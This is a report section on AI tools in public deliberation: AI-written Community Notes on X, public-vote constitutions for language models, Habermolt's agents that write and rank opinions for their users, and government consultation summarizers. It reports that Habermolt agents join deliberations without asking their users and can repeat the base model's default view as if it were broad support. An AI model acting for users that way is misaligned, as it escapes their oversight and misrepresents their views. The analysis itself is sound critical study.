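1. GPT-4o mini reads the post, different subsets of the undecided notes, and the ratings and comments they have received. It writes 100 drafts.
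2. The system removes drafts that are biased or speculative, exceed 280 characters, or contain a link that wasn't in the original notes.
3. A neural network trained on 2.1 million real ratings predicts how a random jury of raters would judge each remaining draft.
4. The Community Notes formula combines the predicted ratings, and the highest-scoring draft wins.

For each juror, the network estimates the probability of each of the three possible ratings, and the system draws a rating at random using those probabilities. Always using the most likely rating would produce too many "helpful" votes and inflate the scores.

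The researchers compared Supernotes with the best existing note on 100 posts. The 42 participants, split equally between left and right, didn't know which note was which. They chose the Supernote 75.2 percent of the time and gave it an average rating of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for the existing note.

This is a closer test of writing against selection than the 2022 experiment with personal opinions, because volunteers write community notes to persuade people on both sides. The Supernotes still did better. However, the researchers used only posts where no existing note had succeeded and where their model predicted that the Supernote would win. The result therefore shows how well the system does when its model predicts a win, which is also when an operator would use it.

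Even so, it's unclear how many Supernotes X would have displayed. Their average bridging score was 0.32, higher than the existing notes' 0.24 but below the threshold of 0.4. The model had predicted a score above 0.4 for each one. Part of the shortfall may be because each note had only about five ratings, and the formula pulls scores toward zero when there are few ratings.

A second experiment tested whether the simulated jury's vote helped to select a better draft. Twenty people compared the winning draft with one picked at random from the same system's output, and preferred the winner 61.5 percent of the time. In an earlier check on real notes, the jury identified the raters' favorite 76 percent of the time when a post had two notes, but only 49 percent when it had more than three.

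### AI writers on the live platform

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. The AI writers research a post and write their own notes instead of merging what volunteers have written. The program therefore selects among separate notes, some of them written by AI, and human raters still decide which ones appear.

The largest AI writer belongs to SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes and develops the Grok models. Miller and colleagues describe how this system, the Community Writer, handles a post:

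- Users draw attention to the post by requesting a note or, for example, by asking Grok whether it is true.
- A model predicts whether any note on the post could succeed, and the system drops most of those that look unpromising.
- Two versions of Grok look for evidence and write drafts. SpaceXAI trained one of them on data about which notes people had found helpful.
- Other models reject drafts that seem unnecessary, poorly sourced or unlikely to win.
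- Volunteers rate the notes that remain, while another model checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that it expects to fail.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those X displayed, while using only 22 percent of the ratings. On 42 percent of posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one. The number of notes displayed each day, from people and AI together, rose 86 percent in about a year.

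Some of this efficiency comes from cutting votes short. Raters decide which notes appear, but the system can withdraw a note after three ratings if its model predicts with enough confidence that the note will fail. A note effectively needs ten ratings to succeed. Predictions also limit which posts get a note. In the largest feed of flagged posts, the first filter dropped about a quarter of those for which a human had written a successful note. An operator could check both steps by letting a random sample of rejected posts and withdrawn notes go through the full process.

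#### Whether the AI notes are better

Outside studies also find that AI notes do well, but differ on how well. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026, when AI accounts wrote 7.4 percent of notes. X displayed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. These rates aren't directly comparable, because humans can write about any post, while AI writers receive posts that users have already flagged.

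Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison. From November 2025 to January 2026 they ran their own AI writer, which published 1,614 notes, and compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The display threshold was reached by 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human notes. But the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for the human notes.

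To get around this, Li and Bakker looked at the individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the average bridging score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes. Raters were also more likely to consider the AI notes neutral and well sourced. The AI notes therefore have a real but modest advantage, which is weakest among right-leaning raters, one side of the divide the program is meant to bridge.

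Writing more corrections hasn't solved the problem of disputed facts. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), DiResta, who studies election rumors, describes false claims that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims, and both people and AI writers submitted corrections, but none won enough support to appear. A bridging rule selects text that both sides accept, so a true statement can fail when one side has a political reason to reject it. This limit matters less for a chatbot's reminder policy, because the operator mainly wants to know what people will accept.

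DiResta also found that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. Miller and colleagues say the Community Writer gets no special access and faces the same quotas as other AI writers, and SpaceXAI has published its code. Still, one company now writes most of the displayed notes and runs the vote on them. Raters would find it hard to remove a slant shared by the company's drafts if few other notes are available.

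### Rules for AI models from public votes

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, which began in 2023, used Pol.is (also written Polis) to collect principles for a language model. Participants submitted 1,127 short statements and cast 38,252 votes to agree, disagree or pass. Pol.is sorts people into groups that vote alike, and found two such groups here. It then measures agreement across them by multiplying, over all the groups,

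(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

The added 1 and 2 stop a statement with very few votes from getting an extreme score. Suppose two groups of equal size cast many votes on two statements. The first statement has 65 percent support in each group, and the second has 90 percent in one group and 40 percent in the other. Both have 65 percent support overall, but the first scores about 0.42 and the second 0.36. Like Community Notes, Pol.is favors the statement with support on both sides.

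The researchers kept the statements with the most agreement across the groups and turned them into a constitution, a list of principles for training. A model compares two responses according to one of the principles, and the final model learns from these choices which responses to prefer. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, on tests covering nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. It did equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer.

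These results show that a company can train on public principles without making the model less capable, but not whether the participants would have approved of the model or whether the lower bias came from the votes or the editing.

#### The editing that no vote covered

Before and after the voting, the researchers made several decisions that could have affected the result. They removed unsuitable submissions, merged similar statements and reworded them as training instructions, typically in the form "Choose the response that is most…".

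That last change can alter the meaning. Suppose all nine people in the chatbot example vote for the statement "AI should be honest about not being human." The four who favor A understand this to mean that the chatbot mustn't lie when a user asks. The edited principle reads "Choose the response that is most honest about not being human." If two answers are truthful but one adds an unrequested reminder that the chatbot isn't human, a model may now pick that one. Training would then push the chatbot toward policy B, which those four people like least. A second vote on the reworded principles would catch this kind of change if voters also saw a few pairs of responses showing what each principle rewards.

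OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment survey left even more to the editors, because participants ranked responses but never voted on a rule. Someone might rank a response first because it includes a reminder or because it is kind, and these reasons would support different rules. The participants' written reasons must have helped researchers and models infer the rules, but participants did not vote on those inferences, on which rules OpenAI adopted or on how it worded them.

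According to Lazar and Manuali, an earlier project by Konya and colleagues (2023) ended with a public vote. A model drafted policies from the statements that caused the least disagreement among participants. The project team chose which drafts went forward, and experts refined them. After participants gave reasons for and against the policies, the team revised them again. The public then voted on each policy and on the whole set, so it could reject the edited versions.

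More recently, SpaceXAI has trained Grok on public ratings of notes. This method involves no written principles, so there are no reworded rules to check. But nobody can read what the model has learned from the ratings, and the final vote on each note is the main protection against the model learning the wrong thing. A company that trained a general chatbot this way couldn't put every answer to a vote.

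### Habermolt: agents that write and vote

Habermolt hands the most work to AI, because its users' agents do both the writing and the ranking. An agent can join a discussion without asking its user, using its memory of earlier interviews. By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 non-binding deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

The agents' opinions are probably more alike than their users' opinions. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within a deliberation, with 1 meaning identical. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions.

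An agent with little information about its user's view may default to the language model's usual answer, and the Schulze method then counts that answer once for every such agent. The winning statement can therefore appear to have broad support when much of that support comes from one model. The comparison isn't conclusive, since only 33 opinions came from interviews, but an operator could reasonably require an interview on the topic before counting an agent's ranking.

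The winning statements also tend to be vague. Two AI judges rated how *actionable* they were, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (text that reads like legislation). The table compares the platform's winners with statements from a single model call that asked for specific proposals. It also shows the share of each judge's clear verdicts in which the statement represented an agent better than a standard single-call statement did.

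| Method | Represents agents better: first judge | Represents agents better: second judge | Actionable: first judge | Actionable: second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's vote | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One call asking for specifics | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly actionable. Their first judge's results support this, but in the second judge's results, the specific statements represented the agents almost as well as the platform's winners did and were much more actionable. The study had only ten deliberations and no ratings from users, so the size of the trade-off remains uncertain.

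The platform's instructions already tell agents to rank vague statements near the bottom, but the winners are still vague. Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winner to make it more specific. This would add another editing step after the vote, and some participants might oppose the new details. The rewritten version should therefore go back to the agents as a new candidate, and preferably to their users too.

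Users have rarely corrected their agents. When they did, they often softened a claim, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. One user complained, "I don't even know what this is saying." These examples come from just 15 critiques, about half of them prompted by an email. They still point to a second gap, because a correction can change the agent's memory, and so its future opinions, but not the opinions it has already submitted in similar deliberations. As an agent participates more often, its user has more old mistakes to find.

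### Public consultations and the missing decision

Governments mostly use AI to read what citizens write. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* draws on 50 cases from 22 countries, collected for a joint study with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Tools that summarize and sort citizens' comments are among the most common, along with translation tools and chatbots that answer questions about how to take part.

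In 2025 the UK government's AI incubator tested one such tool, Consult, on responses to a Scottish government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult groups responses into themes and displays the results for analysts. According to the OECD, it identified themes well, sped up the analysts' review and reduced reviewer bias. But it had trouble finding themes that were missing from its list, and the analysts wanted more control over some steps. A missing theme is a serious fault in a summary because an unusual objection might have appeared only under that theme.

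A UK consultation with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts about three months. The OECD reports an estimate that using Consult everywhere would save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year. It would be worth using some of the saved time to look for what the tool missed.

The second case is closer to drafting. In April 2025, residents of Derry/Londonderry in Northern Ireland met for three days to discuss how to make the town safer and fairer. A tool called Echo transcribed their conversations, picked out topics and opinions, and prepared draft reports for the facilitators. The organizers could have asked the residents, who were in the room, to approve or correct the drafts, but the OECD doesn't mention that they did.

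The OECD doesn't report that the text changed a decision in either case. Its accounts of the other cases mostly describe time saved and people reached. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) likewise highlights a consultation in Cambridge, England, where AI cut analysis time by about half, and one in Finland where more than 18,000 people took part through Pol.is. These results are useful, but a government can read every comment faster without changing its plans in response.

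The OECD says that AI can't repair the weak link between public participation and policy. Fewer than one in three people in its 2023 survey expected their government to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. Officials could test whether a summary has any influence by recording what they intend to do before they read it, then publishing what they decided and which points changed their minds.
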